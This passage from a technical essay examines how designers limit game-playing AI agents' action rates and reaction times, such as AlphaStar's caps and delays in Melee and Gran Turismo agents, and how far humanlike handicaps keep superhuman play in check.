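where T is the length of the game in minutes. Everything depends on which actions count as effective. It is easy to discard a second selection of a group that the player has already selected. But an order to train a worker and an order that saves a unit at the last moment both have an effect, and each adds one to the total. EPM would have removed most of MaNa's early peak. It would still have treated Serral's repeated key presses as the equal of AlphaStar's combat orders, provided that each press changed a unit.

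A designer who wants an agent to be as fast as a professional therefore has to specify what the professional is doing when the speed is measured. International Business Times reports that Grok 5 has a rule of this kind, with clicks no faster than a professional's. In StarCraft II, a rule like that could mean a cap of 600 APM if it were based on players' overall peaks, or about 300 if it were based on their usual speed in fights.

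### Spam clicking and the loose cap

Some critics traced AlphaStar's generous cap to its imitation of human players. In their account, the agent picked up spam clicking from the recorded games and never unlearned it. Under a tight cap, the useless clicks would have left too few actions for the agent to learn anything better, so DeepMind had to loosen the cap. The agent then used the extra actions for precise commands in fights.

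The first part is right. DeepMind's researchers said after the matches that imitation had made the agents "spammy", especially with move commands, and that their effective action rate was much lower than their total rate. There is no direct evidence for the rest. The researchers said they took the limits from human statistics, which is enough to explain a loose cap. Those statistics included key repeats and redundant clicks, so a cap based on them would be too high for an agent that needed neither.

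The theory also requires the agent to spam in quiet periods and stop in fights, since a click can't be both wasted and effective. This is possible and would fit Korzekwa's finding that AlphaStar's combat bursts contained no spam. But if spam had been the obstacle, DeepMind could have tried removing redundant clicks from the recorded games or penalizing the agent very slightly for each click. Nobody outside the company knows whether it tried either.

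### The later limit

The cap of 22 non-duplicate actions per five seconds applied to the version of AlphaStar that played on Blizzard's public ladder in 2019. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the December 2018 version was less restricted in how often it could act; its five-second allowance was more than twice as large.

The new limit stopped agents from saving up actions over long periods. An agent that does nothing for 50 seconds still gets only 22 actions in the next five seconds. In the ten-second fight example, it can take at most 44 actions during the fight and 220 outside it, for a total of 660 points, which is less than it would score at a steady 5 actions a second.

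An agent can still save its actions for a burst within the five seconds. A game step lasts about 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acts on every step can use all 22 actions in about 990 milliseconds, at more than 1,300 APM, and then wait for four seconds. Over a single second, the new limit permits exactly as many actions as the old ones did, because only the length of a game step restricts the agent. In live games the burst would probably have taken longer, because AlphaStar had a delay of about 110 milliseconds. If it had to finish each action before starting the next, 22 actions would have taken about 2.4 seconds.

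Repeated actions are another gap in the limit. Mathieu and colleagues describe a version of the interface that lets the agent repeat some actions up to four times in one step, to match what people do by pressing a key very fast. If repeats don't count, 22 actions can become 88 commands. The option is mainly useful for producing many Zerg units at once and probably doesn't help much in a fight. But any repeats the agent sent out of habit didn't count against the new limit, so the later agent's success doesn't refute the theory about spam clicking.

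Vinyals and colleagues compared the speeds of the final agents with those of humans on the ladder, as measured by the game:

| Race | AlphaStar: average | AlphaStar: maximum | Humans: average | Humans: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 755 | 260 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 621 | 234 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 1,192 | 317 | 4,199 |

They emphasize that the agent's peaks were substantially lower than the human ones. But nobody makes 4,199 separate decisions in a minute. The highest human figures almost certainly come from repeated keys, so they are a poor measure of how fast people fight. Korzekwa's analysis of ladder replays is more useful, although it was less thorough than his analysis of the earlier games. In the ladder replays, the agent's speed peaked at 380 APM, outside combat.

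TLO, who had played the first version, said the new one had excellent control but didn't feel superhuman. He advised DeepMind on the limits and is one of the paper's authors, so he wasn't an independent judge. Korzekwa notes that DeepMind had its own reason to be strict, since it wanted to test the agent on opponents who didn't know they were facing a computer, and superhuman bursts could have revealed that they were.

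The ladder agents reached ratings of 6,275 with the Protoss, 6,048 with the Terran and 5,835 with the Zerg. TLO's rating was 6,334. The first version of the agent had beaten him 5–0, but the new version was rated slightly below him with its best race. The tighter limit may be part of the reason, but the new agents also had to use a camera and play on several maps, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the bursts had helped.

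### Other ways to limit the rate

Irpan suggested adding a shorter window, of perhaps one second, to limit the bursts. This would help, but an agent could still bunch its actions within any window. With 5 actions allowed per second, it could send all 5 in under a quarter of a second. A human can also press several keys in that time, so once the bursts are small enough, they give the agent little advantage.

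The table uses the earlier example to roughly compare designers' other options. It assumes that the agent can act once per game step, and the last row ignores the cost itself.

| Rule | Most actions in one second | Most actions in the fight | Points in the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action every 0.2 seconds | 5 | 50 | 750 |
| The four limits of December 2018 | 22 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 22 actions per 5 seconds | 22 | 44 | 660 |
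| Bucket of 10 tokens, refilled at 5 a second | 15 | 60 | 840 |
| A cost of 2 points per action | 22 | 224 | 2,240 |

*Fixed spacing* lets the agent act only at regular intervals, which rules out bursts. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced PySC2, had its agents act once every eight game frames, or about 180 times a minute, which it called reasonable for an intermediate player. But an agent with fixed spacing can't speed up when a person would. Professionals often exceed 500 actions a minute in bursts, and the agent can match that only if it is allowed to act that fast all game. The 2017 interface also made selecting a unit and giving it an order separate actions, so pulling one wounded soldier out of a fight took two actions, or about 0.7 seconds.

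A fixed interval between actions also reveals little about an agent's speed if one action can issue several commands. The agent in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (2019) made one decision every two seconds, and the paper infers that its APM was no higher than a human's. But each decision was a macro-action, which can stand for a series of commands, so the game may have received more than thirty commands a minute. The agent beat a novice 5–0 and a Gold league player 4–1, after both players had agreed not to block the entrances to their bases.

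A *token bucket*, a device that network engineers use to control traffic, allows bursts of a chosen size. The agent pays one token per action. Tokens arrive at a steady rate of r per second until the bucket holds its maximum of b, and any further tokens are lost. In t seconds the agent can therefore take at most

b + r × t

actions. There are no windows whose edges the agent could exploit, and the designer sets the average and the burst separately. The weakness is that an agent will fill the bucket before every fight, so b has to be a burst that the designer is willing to see every time. A human who makes one brilliant burst in a game is not a good guide to it. With b = 50 and r = 5, the bucket allows 100 actions in the ten-second fight and 1,200 points in the minute, exactly like the limits of December 2018. As b shrinks towards a single token, the rule turns into fixed spacing.

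The designer can also subtract reward for every action, which should stop the agent from spam clicking. But this penalty doesn't prevent bursts, because the actions in a burst are the most valuable ones. In the example, a penalty of 2 points per action makes the agent stop acting outside the fight and act on every game step during it.

A penalty that rises with speed works better. If the first action in any second loses the agent 1 point, the second action 2 points, and so on, the agent will take up to 10 actions a second in the fight and one a second elsewhere. To bring the fight down to 5 actions a second, the designer has to double all the penalties. But then even the first action outside the fight loses more points than it is worth, so the agent stops looking after its economy.

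## Reaction delays and prediction across them

A rate cap doesn't slow an agent's reflexes. An agent limited to 22 actions every five seconds can still react within a few hundredths of a second when its opponent starts to attack. To prevent this, designers add a delay, often of about a quarter of a second, which is how long an average person takes to react to something they see. The delay limits how quickly the agent can respond to surprises, but it has much less effect when the agent can predict what will happen.

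### Four kinds of lateness

People use "reaction time" for four different things:

- An *observation delay* is a fixed time between an event and the moment the agent can see it.
- An *action delay* is a fixed time between the agent's choice of an action and its effect in the game.
- *Frame skip* lets the agent act only once every few frames, so it may have to wait for its next turn.
- A *self-chosen wait* is time that the agent decides to let pass before it looks at the game again.

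Suppose that an agent has an observation delay and an action delay of 100 milliseconds each, and gets a turn every 50 milliseconds. Its opponent attacks at time zero:

| Time | What happens | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The opponent starts an attack | |
| 100 ms | The attack appears in the agent's observations | 100 ms of observation delay |
| 130 ms | The agent's next turn comes round, but it had already decided to sit out two turns | 30 ms from frame skip |
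| 230 ms | The agent looks at the game and chooses to block | 100 ms of self-chosen wait |
| 330 ms | The block begins | 100 ms of action delay |

The agent takes 330 milliseconds to react, but a designer who quoted only the action delay would report 100. The two fixed delays apply to every reaction. The time lost to frame skip depends on when the attack falls between turns, and the agent chooses how long it then waits.

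OpenAI Five's reaction time came from frame skip and an action delay. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent received the game in bundles of four frames. While it computed its response to frames 1 to 4, the game continued through frames 5 to 8, so the response could take effect in frame 9 at the earliest. The agent therefore reacted to an unexpected event in frame 4 after five frames (167 milliseconds) and to one in frame 1 after eight (267 milliseconds). Berner and colleagues wanted to bring reaction times closer to the human scale and to save computing time, but letting the game run while the agent computed served only to save computing time. They also let the agent choose the exact frame within each bundle for its action, but it never learned to use this option.

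AlphaStar's delay of about 110 milliseconds came on top of the waits it chose for itself. According to Vinyals and colleagues, these averaged 370 milliseconds and could last several seconds. A surprise usually falls partway through a wait, so the average reaction time is not the sum of the two figures. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, the agent would notice a surprise after 185 milliseconds on average and react after 295. Uneven waits make the average reaction slower, because a surprise is more likely to fall in a long wait than in a short one. If half the waits lasted 100 milliseconds and half lasted 640, the average wait would still be 370, but the average reaction would take 394. An agent can also choose short waits when it expects a fight, so it may react quickly in fights even if its average reaction is slow.

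### Why the last observation isn't enough

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, showed how to turn a problem with observation or action delays into one with no delays but more states. The two kinds of delay are equivalent for this purpose. The conversion depends on k, the number of steps between the latest state the agent has observed and the moment its next action takes effect.

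Reinforcement learning normally relies on the *Markov property*: given the present state and the next action, nothing that happened earlier helps to predict what comes next. With a delay, the agent's latest observation no longer has this property. Take a character in a corridor of numbered cells who moves one cell left or right at each step. The delay is two steps, and the agent last saw the character in cell 5. Where the character is now depends on the two moves the agent has sent since:

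| Moves already sent | Present cell |
|---|---|
| Left, left | 3 |
| Left, right | 5 |
| Right, left | 5 |
| Right, right | 7 |

If there is a pit in cell 8, another move to the right is fatal in the last row and safe in the others. An agent that knows only "cell 5" can't tell these cases apart. It can if it also remembers its own moves. So the designer replaces the state with a short history, made up of the last observed state and the k actions sent since:

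x_t = (s_{t−k}, a_{t−k}, a_{t−k+1}, …, a_{t−1})

At the next step, the agent observes s_{t−k+1}. The probabilities of that state depend only on s_{t−k} and a_{t−k}, which are both in the history x_t. To form the next history, the agent replaces s_{t−k} with the new observation, drops a_{t−k} and adds its newest action at the end. Since x_t and the newest action are enough to predict the next history, the Markov property holds again and ordinary training methods apply. Leaving the actions out can severely hurt performance. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), an agent with a one-step delay did little better than random when it saw only the late observations, but the same algorithm learned the task once it also received the past action.

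The drawback is that each observed state has |A|^k possible histories, where |A| is the number of actions and k is the delay in steps. The corridor has 4 histories per cell at a delay of two steps and 1,024 at ten. The Melee agents chose among 54 actions, so a delay of seven turns gives about 1.3 trillion histories for every observed state. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) proved in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general and that finding the best plan under delay is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method works in every case. A neural network can generalize from one history to another, so it doesn't have to visit them all, but it still has to learn how the pending actions will change the game.

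However, many histories lead to the same state. The corridor's 1,024 histories of ten moves end in only 11 different cells. Walsh and colleagues' agent therefore starts from the last observation, simulates the actions sent since, and acts as if the result were the present state. This loses nothing if the game has no randomness and the model is right. In a small maze with delays of up to ten steps, the agent quickly learned to play optimally at every delay, while planning over full histories became too slow beyond a delay of five. At the longer delays, even the best agent that ignored the delay did worse than one that moved at random.

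Chance limits what simulation can do. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, calculated the loss in a tiny example. A game has two states and switches between them with probability p at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches the state in which the action lands. With a delay of m steps, the best fixed rule scores on average

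(1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

points per step. For different values of p, this gives:

| Chance of switching | No delay | 1 step | 7 steps | 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A designer can't tell from the length of a delay alone how much it will handicap an agent, because the effect also depends on how predictable the game is. Delay makes no difference in a game that always switches, since the agent can predict it perfectly, but a single step of delay leaves the agent guessing in a game that switches at random half the time.

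### The Melee agents

Firoiu and colleagues' 2017 Melee agent reacted in 2 frames, or 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200 milliseconds. In games against ten ranked professionals, it scored 65 knockouts and conceded 36. Its designers acknowledged that its reaction speed was unrealistic, but pointed out that it played as Captain Falcon, perhaps the worst of the popular characters for exploiting fast reactions, since his attacks take about 15 frames to become dangerous.

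This argument applies only to the agent's attacks. The agent's opponents were generally playing Captain Falcon too, so when they attacked, it had about 13 frames to respond after noticing, while a person would have had at most 3.

Firoiu and colleagues then delayed the agent's actions and gave the network the recent frames and the actions it had sent. Agents with a delay of 2 or 4 frames were still fairly strong, but performance fell sharply at around 6 to 10 frames. If these were game frames rather than agent turns, the drop came at around 100 to 167 milliseconds, which is still faster than a human. They gave no scores, and they suspected that the handicap itself was not the only cause. A delay also separates each action from its reward, which makes it harder to learn which action earned the reward. Part of the drop may therefore have been a failure of training, so we can't use it to measure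 how much the original agent owed to its reflexes.

Firoiu returned to the problem with Ju and Tenenbaum in *At Human Speed*, using a training method called IMPALA. They put a queue of actions between the agent and the game. Each new action went to the back of the queue while the game carried out the one at the front, and the agent could see the whole queue. They first trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays significantly lowered scores in five games and had mixed effects in Ms. Pac-Man. In Melee, they trained agents for a day against the built-in opponent, with delays of 0, 50, 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. Performance again dropped dramatically as the delay grew.

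The agents had all the information they needed in principle, but they had to work out for themselves what it implied. A Melee character is always in one of more than three hundred animation states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and the right action depends on which. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum therefore trained a second network, P, to predict the next state from the current state and an action. With a delay of d turns, the agent starts from the state it sees and runs the model once for each action in the queue:

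ŝ₀ = s_t  ŝ_{i+1} = P(ŝ_i, a_{t−d+i})

After d rounds, ŝ_d is the model's estimate of the state in which the new action will take effect, and the agent chooses its action for that state. The model learned by comparing its predictions with what happened. One of its networks adjusted the old state, which suits positions and speeds, a second generated an entirely new state, and a third set how to mix the two.

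They also dealt with the problem suspected in 2017. An action can't earn a reward that arrives before the action reaches the game, so in training they credited each action only with rewards from d turns later onward.

To test the model, they trained three agents, each with a delay of four turns (200 milliseconds), that predicted zero, two or four turns ahead. Against the built-in opponent, prediction made the agents slightly worse, because running the model slowed training and this opponent was easy to exploit anyway. When the agents trained against each other, the one that predicted all four turns won by a wide margin, even against the one that predicted two.

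The final opponent was "Professor Pro", the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. These agents acted every second frame. With a delay of d turns and a turn every f frames, the average reaction time is d × f + (f − 1)/2 frames. The times in the table come from this formula.

| Delay | Reaction time | Turns predicted | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 turns | 208 ms | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
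| 6 turns | 208 ms | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 turns | 242 ms | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

An agent with roughly human reactions could therefore win games against a highly ranked professional, though it lost more often than it won. The results are weaker evidence that prediction was responsible. If the two agents with the six-turn delay had been equally good, the predicting one would have had all three wins about 15% of the time by chance. The wide margin in the games between agents is stronger evidence.

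Prediction also takes time. At a delay of nine turns, the agent had to run its model nine times before every action, and it could no longer keep up with the game.

### What a delay leaves untouched

A constant delay shifts every input by the same amount, so the gaps between inputs stay the same. Suppose an agent with a delay of 14 frames presses the jump button in frame 100 and releases it in frame 102. The game receives the press in frame 114 and the release in frame 116, and the character makes a short hop as intended. The same is true of any sequence the agent can plan in advance, as long as the opponent can't interrupt it. A delay also doesn't limit the number of inputs. The delayed agents that faced Professor Pro could still act 1,800 times a minute.

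A delayed agent also keeps its advantage when it can predict what will happen. In Melee, a player generally can't cancel an attack once it has started, and some attacks last for a second or more. An agent with a quarter-second delay may still be able to work out when such an attack will end and time its counterattack to the exact frame.

The agent can no longer wait for the opponent's choice and then answer it. With a reaction time of 14.5 frames, it has half a frame left to respond to an attack that takes 15 frames to become dangerous. Many other characters have attacks that take half as long, which are too fast for the agent to respond to. It has to commit before it knows what is coming, as a person does. This is a gain for a designer who wants to see anticipation and bluffing.

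The 2018 model was probably weakest here, because it treated the opponent as part of the environment. It predicted a single estimate for each position and was trained to minimize squared error. If an opponent is equally likely to dodge left or right, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the middle, where the opponent won't be. The designers suggested modeling the opponent's actions separately but didn't try it.

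The same distinction weakens the proposal, made in the discussion of Korzekwa's essay, to limit StarCraft agents with a single long delay. An agent knows its own pending orders and can work out much of the rest from the rules, such as how far a unit will walk in half a second, so the delay really hides only the opponent's new decisions.

People also predict across their reaction delays, which gave Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum the idea. In the *flash-lag effect*, an illusion, people see a moving object ahead of where it was when the light reached their eyes, apparently because the brain fills in where the object should be by now. This would explain how someone with slow reactions can catch a baseball. Professional Melee players also shorten the delay by listening for sounds in certain situations, since people react somewhat faster to sounds than to sights.

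An agent that predicts is therefore not cheating, but it may predict from better information than a person has. The Melee agents read positions and speeds from the game's memory, while a human has to judge them by eye. Guessing an opponent's next move is close to what most designers mean by skill, but calculating exactly where a falling character will land is more like having perfect aim.

### Newer methods

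Better training methods have made long delays less of an obstacle. Derman, Dalal and Mannor's agent, which also predicts the state in which its action will take effect, beat two standard alternatives in 39 of 42 experiments with delays of up to 25 steps, including on Atari games. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) merge all histories that imply the same present state, which would reduce the corridor's 1,024 histories to 11 cells. If the game has no randomness, the agent has to distinguish no more states than it would without a delay. If it does, the merging is only approximate, but they prove a limit on how much the agent can lose by it.

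*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) addresses a weakness of step-by-step prediction, which is that each prediction builds on the errors of the last. If the model is off by at most ε in one step, and each step can multiply an existing error by L, the total error after k steps can reach

ε × (1 − L^k) / (1 − L)

With L = 1.1, this is about 11ε after 8 steps and 201ε after 32. The paper's method, DFBT, instead predicts all the missing states at once from the last observation and the actions sent since. It learns this from recordings made without a delay.

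The researchers tested DFBT on three simulated robots and scored it on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is a standard agent's performance without a delay. At a delay of 128 steps, DFBT scored 0.41, 0.20 and 0.40, while the best of six other methods scored 0.15, 0.09 and 0.11. At 8 steps, it had no advantage over the best methods that learn from full histories. Each prediction took about 4 milliseconds regardless of the delay, whereas two step-by-step methods needed 15 and 27 milliseconds at 128 steps. A similar method might have kept the 2018 Melee agent running at longer delays. But these robots had no opponents, so the results don't show that DFBT could predict one.

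Random delays are harder to handle than constant ones. Observations can arrive in the wrong order, and if each one shows only part of the game, the newest isn't enough to work out the present state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) describes an agent that combines all the observations received so far into one estimate of that state. In the DFBT experiments, random delays hurt some methods more than long constant ones did. One of the strongest history-based methods scored 0.87 on the hopping robot with a constant delay of 8 steps, but only 0.20 when the delay varied between 1 and 8. DFBT scored 0.77 with the constant delay and 0.86 with the random one.

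A random action delay would also change the time between inputs, which a constant delay preserves. Suppose an agent holds the jump button for two frames to make a short hop. If the press takes 13 frames to arrive and the release takes 17, the button is held for six frames in the game, and the short hop becomes a full jump.

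## Whether superhuman play survives a humanlike delay

Agents with reaction times of about a quarter of a second have beaten strong human players at Dota 2 and Quake III, and have set superhuman lap times in the racing game Gran Turismo. In Melee, agents with a similar delay lost more games than they won against a top professional. These results come from very different tests, and few compare agents with and without a delay.

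An agent that reacts in 250 milliseconds may still be much faster than its human opponents. People need about that long to respond to a signal in a controlled experiment, but Berner and colleagues think they are probably slower during a game of Dota. The people who played Quake III with DeepMind's agents took 559 milliseconds on average to shoot at an opponent who had just come into view, though that included time spent turning to aim.

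### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's Dota 2 agent originally had a reaction time of 80 milliseconds, which its frame skip alone would explain. The agent received frames in bundles of four. If it could respond as soon as a bundle arrived, the delay would be one frame for an event in the last frame and four for an event in the first. The average would be 2.5 frames, or 83 milliseconds at Dota's 30 frames a second.

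In July 2018, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds. The increase roughly matches the four frames, or 133 milliseconds, that the game advanced while the agent computed its action. This delay brings the average reaction time to 217 milliseconds, the figure Berner and colleagues report for the finished agent.

OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of changes in gameplay, because the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. This was only an impression. OpenAI gave no win rates from before and after the change, and it lifted several restrictions on the game in the same announcement, so a moderate loss of strength would have been easy to miss. For example, both teams had previously used the same five heroes, and the agent now had to handle a pool of 18.

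The agent's later record is better evidence. In August 2018, with the slower reactions already in place, it won two of three games against a team of commentators and former professionals. It then lost two of three to Team Secret, a professional team, and both of its games at The International, the game's most important tournament. From October 2018 to April 2019 it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams, including the 2–0 win over the world champions, OG. Its reaction time was about the same at the end of this period as at the start, so faster reactions can't explain the improvement.

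Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of the interface. It won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. Two agents with the same reaction time can evidently differ greatly in skill.

A delay of 217 milliseconds still left OpenAI Five with advantages over people. The delay was the same in every situation and for everything visible to the team, whereas a person reacts late, or not at all, to events on parts of the map they aren't looking at. Each of the five heroes had its own copy of the network, and all five copies received nearly identical observations, so no hero had to tell another what it had seen. The agent also judged very precisely when a badly wounded hero could risk attacking. Receiving the health of every visible unit as a number at every step presumably helped, and a delay of a few frames hardly affects that judgement.

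The matches also differed from ordinary Dota. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but the agent supported only 17, so the professionals could use only part of what they knew about the game. The agent used hand-written rules to buy items and control the courier that delivers them. Berner and colleagues believe it could eventually have done better without these rules.

### Quake III

Jaderberg and colleagues couldn't measure reaction times directly in Capture the Flag, so they timed how long players took to respond after a new opponent entered their 90-degree field of view. Players "tag" opponents by shooting them, which sends the opponents back to their starting point. Before a player could hit an opponent, the opponent had to come within a narrow cone at the center of the player's view, which took less than 200 milliseconds on average for both agents and people. Agents first attempted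 a tag after 258 milliseconds on average, and people after 559. The gap was wider for successful tags, at 233 milliseconds for agents and 627 for people.

The researchers then interfered with fully trained agents' ability to fire and had them play against a team of scripted bots of medium strength. With accuracy reduced to about the human level, the agents won less often than before but still more often than people did, though their average lead in flags was now about the same as people's. Slowing the agents' successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds had no effect on their win rate. At 448 milliseconds, they still won 85% of their games.

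Tests like these can understate or overstate how well agents play with a humanlike delay. The agents had no chance to adapt to the handicap, for instance by avoiding duels that they would now lose, so retraining might have recovered some of the lost wins. But the handicap affected only their shooting, so they still saw every opponent immediately and could dodge, turn or run at once. Even 448 milliseconds is much shorter than the 627 that people needed.

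In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. The original agents acted 4,500 times in a five-minute game, or once every 67 milliseconds, so the delay lasted four turns if the new agents acted at the same rate. If the new agents otherwise responded like the original ones, they would have attempted their first tag after about 525 milliseconds, close to the human average.

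Strong human players won 21% of their games against the delayed agents, and intermediate players won 12%. Testers looking for exploitable weaknesses won 30%. After twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers in the earlier study won 25% of their games against agents without a delay and drew 6%. The delay seems to have helped the testers only a little, though the two studies may have differed in other ways.

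The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered more flags. DeepMind concluded that the agents had no advantage in tagging, but equal numbers of tags don't prove that. A player who rarely misses can get the same number of tags from fewer fights and spend the rest of the game on the flags. The delay may have removed the agents' advantage in speed but not in accuracy.

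This is still the most convincing of the delay experiments, because the agents learned under the delay, played from pixels through an emulated controller, and faced human opponents. In some respects they were worse equipped than people, since they saw the game at a resolution of only 84 by 84 pixels. That may be why the original agents made 0.5% of their tags at long range, compared with 17% for people.

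"Superhuman" may be too strong for these agents, though. The original tournament recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and counted the best fifth as strong, so beating strong players did not necessarily mean beating professionals. People could also exploit the agents' habits. On one fixed map, the two testers learned which routes the undelayed agents preferred, and after six hours they were winning consistently by avoiding those routes, despite the agents' fast reactions.

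### AlphaStar

AlphaStar's reaction times are harder to interpret because DeepMind reported them as averages over a whole game. When the company announced the first version in January 2019, it gave an average of 350 milliseconds between observation and action. The later version chose its own waits, which Vinyals and colleagues report averaged 370 milliseconds overall.

The agent couldn't change its latency of about 110 milliseconds, but it could choose to wait as little as one game step (45 milliseconds). If it always chose the shortest wait, it would react to a surprise in 110 to 155 milliseconds. The cap on its actions would stop it from acting at that pace for long, but a few quick orders can decide a fight.

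An average can hide this completely. Suppose that an agent reacts in 130 milliseconds during fights and in 400 at other times, and that a tenth of all surprises come during fights. Its average reaction time is then

0.1 × 130 + 0.9 × 400 = 373 milliseconds

The agent reacts about twice as fast as a person in every fight, even though it looks slower. OpenAI Five could not have done the same, because its reaction time didn't depend on the situation.

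Vinyals and colleagues published the distribution of AlphaStar's waits over all frames but gave no separate figures for fights, so it is unclear how quickly the agent reacted in them. Training could have taught it to save its short waits for fights, just as it could with its actions.

AlphaStar is poor evidence on delays for two further reasons. Vinyals and colleagues tested it with action caps from zero to twice the normal limit, but they report no comparable test with slower reactions. The final version was also rated above 99.8% of ranked players but below TLO, so its play was not superhuman.

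### Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy is Sony AI's agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports its 2021 results against some of the world's best players. In July the agent beat three of them in time trials, in which each driver tries to set the fastest lap. Four copies of the agent also raced as a team against four human drivers and lost by 86 points to 70. After further work on the agent, its team won the October rematch by 104 points to 52.

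Sophy took 23 to 30 milliseconds to communicate with the game and compute an action. It acted ten times a second, so an unexpected event came an average of 50 milliseconds before its next action, for a total reaction time of about 75 milliseconds. To test how much this speed mattered, Wurman and colleagues retrained the agent with its observations delayed by 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. In time trials on one track, Lago Maggiore, it set a superhuman lap time at all three delays.

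Maggiore was the hardest of the available tracks for this test, because people came closest to the agent there. Even without a delay, the agent's average lap on Maggiore was only about as fast as the best lap by any of more than 17,700 players. Wurman and colleagues report that the delayed agents were superhuman but don't give their lap times, so it's unclear how much the delay slowed them.

A delay does little harm in a time trial because almost nothing unexpected happens. The agent always received the outline of roughly the next six seconds of track. At 200 kilometers an hour, a car covers about 14 meters in a quarter of a second and 333 meters in six seconds, so the agent received the shape of a corner long before it had to brake. Otherwise, it only had to predict the motion of its own car, which follows from the steering and braking it had already chosen.

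Other results also suggest that Sophy's speed did not come from quick reactions. Wurman and colleagues tested the agent at 5 to 60 actions a second and found no substantial gain above 10. They also analyzed where the champion driver Igor Fraga lost time to the agent. In most of the hardest corners, he gained a little by braking later but then had to go through more slowly.

Valerio Gallo, another of the three drivers, had lost on Maggiore with a lap of 114.466 seconds against the agent's 114.249. The drivers could watch a "ghost" of the agent's car as they drove, and Gallo later improved his time to 114.181, which would have won the July trial. More practice may explain some of this, but the other two drivers also said that the agent had shown them better lines through the corners, which people can learn, unlike a 75-millisecond reaction time.

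The delay tests don't cover the team races, where other drivers constantly do unexpected things. A human driver may brake slightly earlier than the agent would, and an agent that doesn't expect this will hit the car in front and receive a penalty. Agents that had trained only against copies of themselves were badly prepared for this even without a delay. A quarter-second delay could make close racing much more dangerous or force the agent to leave larger gaps. Sophy would still have its other advantages. It perceived cars behind it as clearly as those ahead and had exact figures for the load on each tire.

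According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, Sophy is now a permanent feature of a game with millions of players. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* describes a later agent that set superhuman times without needing the exact map while driving. It used only a camera view and measurements that a car could make on board.

### Melee since 2018

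The 2017 Melee agent, Phillip, had no added delay. In games against Gravy, one of the leading Captain Falcon players, it scored eight knockouts and lost five lives, according to Quartz's *A Super Smash Bros-playing AI has taught itself*. The delayed agents of 2018 lost to Professor Pro, but they came close enough that *At Human Speed* predicts truly superhuman agents with human reactions would be possible with some more work.

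vladfi1 explains in *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)* that Phillip's successor starts by imitating recorded human games, which makes it play much more like a person. Professionals had found the first Phillip's favorite combinations of moves strange and almost inhuman, according to NVIDIA's *Self-Taught AI Bot Beat Professional Players at Super Smash Bros* (2017). The successor's project page links to recordings, including one of a match with the player Aklo, but gives no results against professionals.

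Long delays are now common among Melee agents. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, also called Faynt, against fourteen released agents, all with delays of 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 milliseconds), well above the average human reaction time. Faynt had no added delay and won 240 of the 244 games in which both sides played the same character.

Janati and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of this difference. They also played 68 games against a version of Slippi-AI without a delay, and Faynt won them all. Faynt can evidently win without faster reactions, but the delay may still have mattered in the other games. Faynt was so dominant that removing an opponent's delay could have made it much stronger and it would still have lost every game. The undelayed opponent may also have been weaker than the released agents in other ways. A proper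 test would train the same agent with and without the delay and have both versions play the same opponents.

Faynt has no delay because its designers wanted the strongest agent they could build. *Project Nabla writeup* (2022) describes an earlier Melee agent that also did not address reaction delay, but it notes that many players consider an AI opponent fair only if its reactions are comparable to theirs.

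An agent trained by imitation can react with a humanlike delay even if its interface would let it respond in the next frame. Faynt first learned from about 840,000 human games, in which players always respond to something they saw a moment earlier. An agent that copies their inputs accurately will copy this delay too. Reinforcement learning can then shorten its reactions if faster ones win more games. A designer who wants humanlike reactions therefore has to measure them after the last stage of training, unless the interface enforces them.

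Eight years after *At Human Speed*, this evidence does not settle the paper's prediction about superhuman play, because Faynt's 2026 results come from games against other programs, played without a delay.

### Which advantages survive

How much a humanlike reaction delay hurts an agent depends on the game. An agent racing alone on a track has no opponent to respond to. Flag runs in Quake III and team fights in Dota 2 usually last long enough that a response a quarter of a second late is still useful, but many attacks in Melee are too fast for such a late response to help.

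Differences in training could also explain part of this pattern. OpenAI Five trained for ten months on a very large number of machines, while the Melee agents that played with a delay trained for three to ten days. Delays may hurt most in Melee, or researchers may have put the least effort into overcoming them there.

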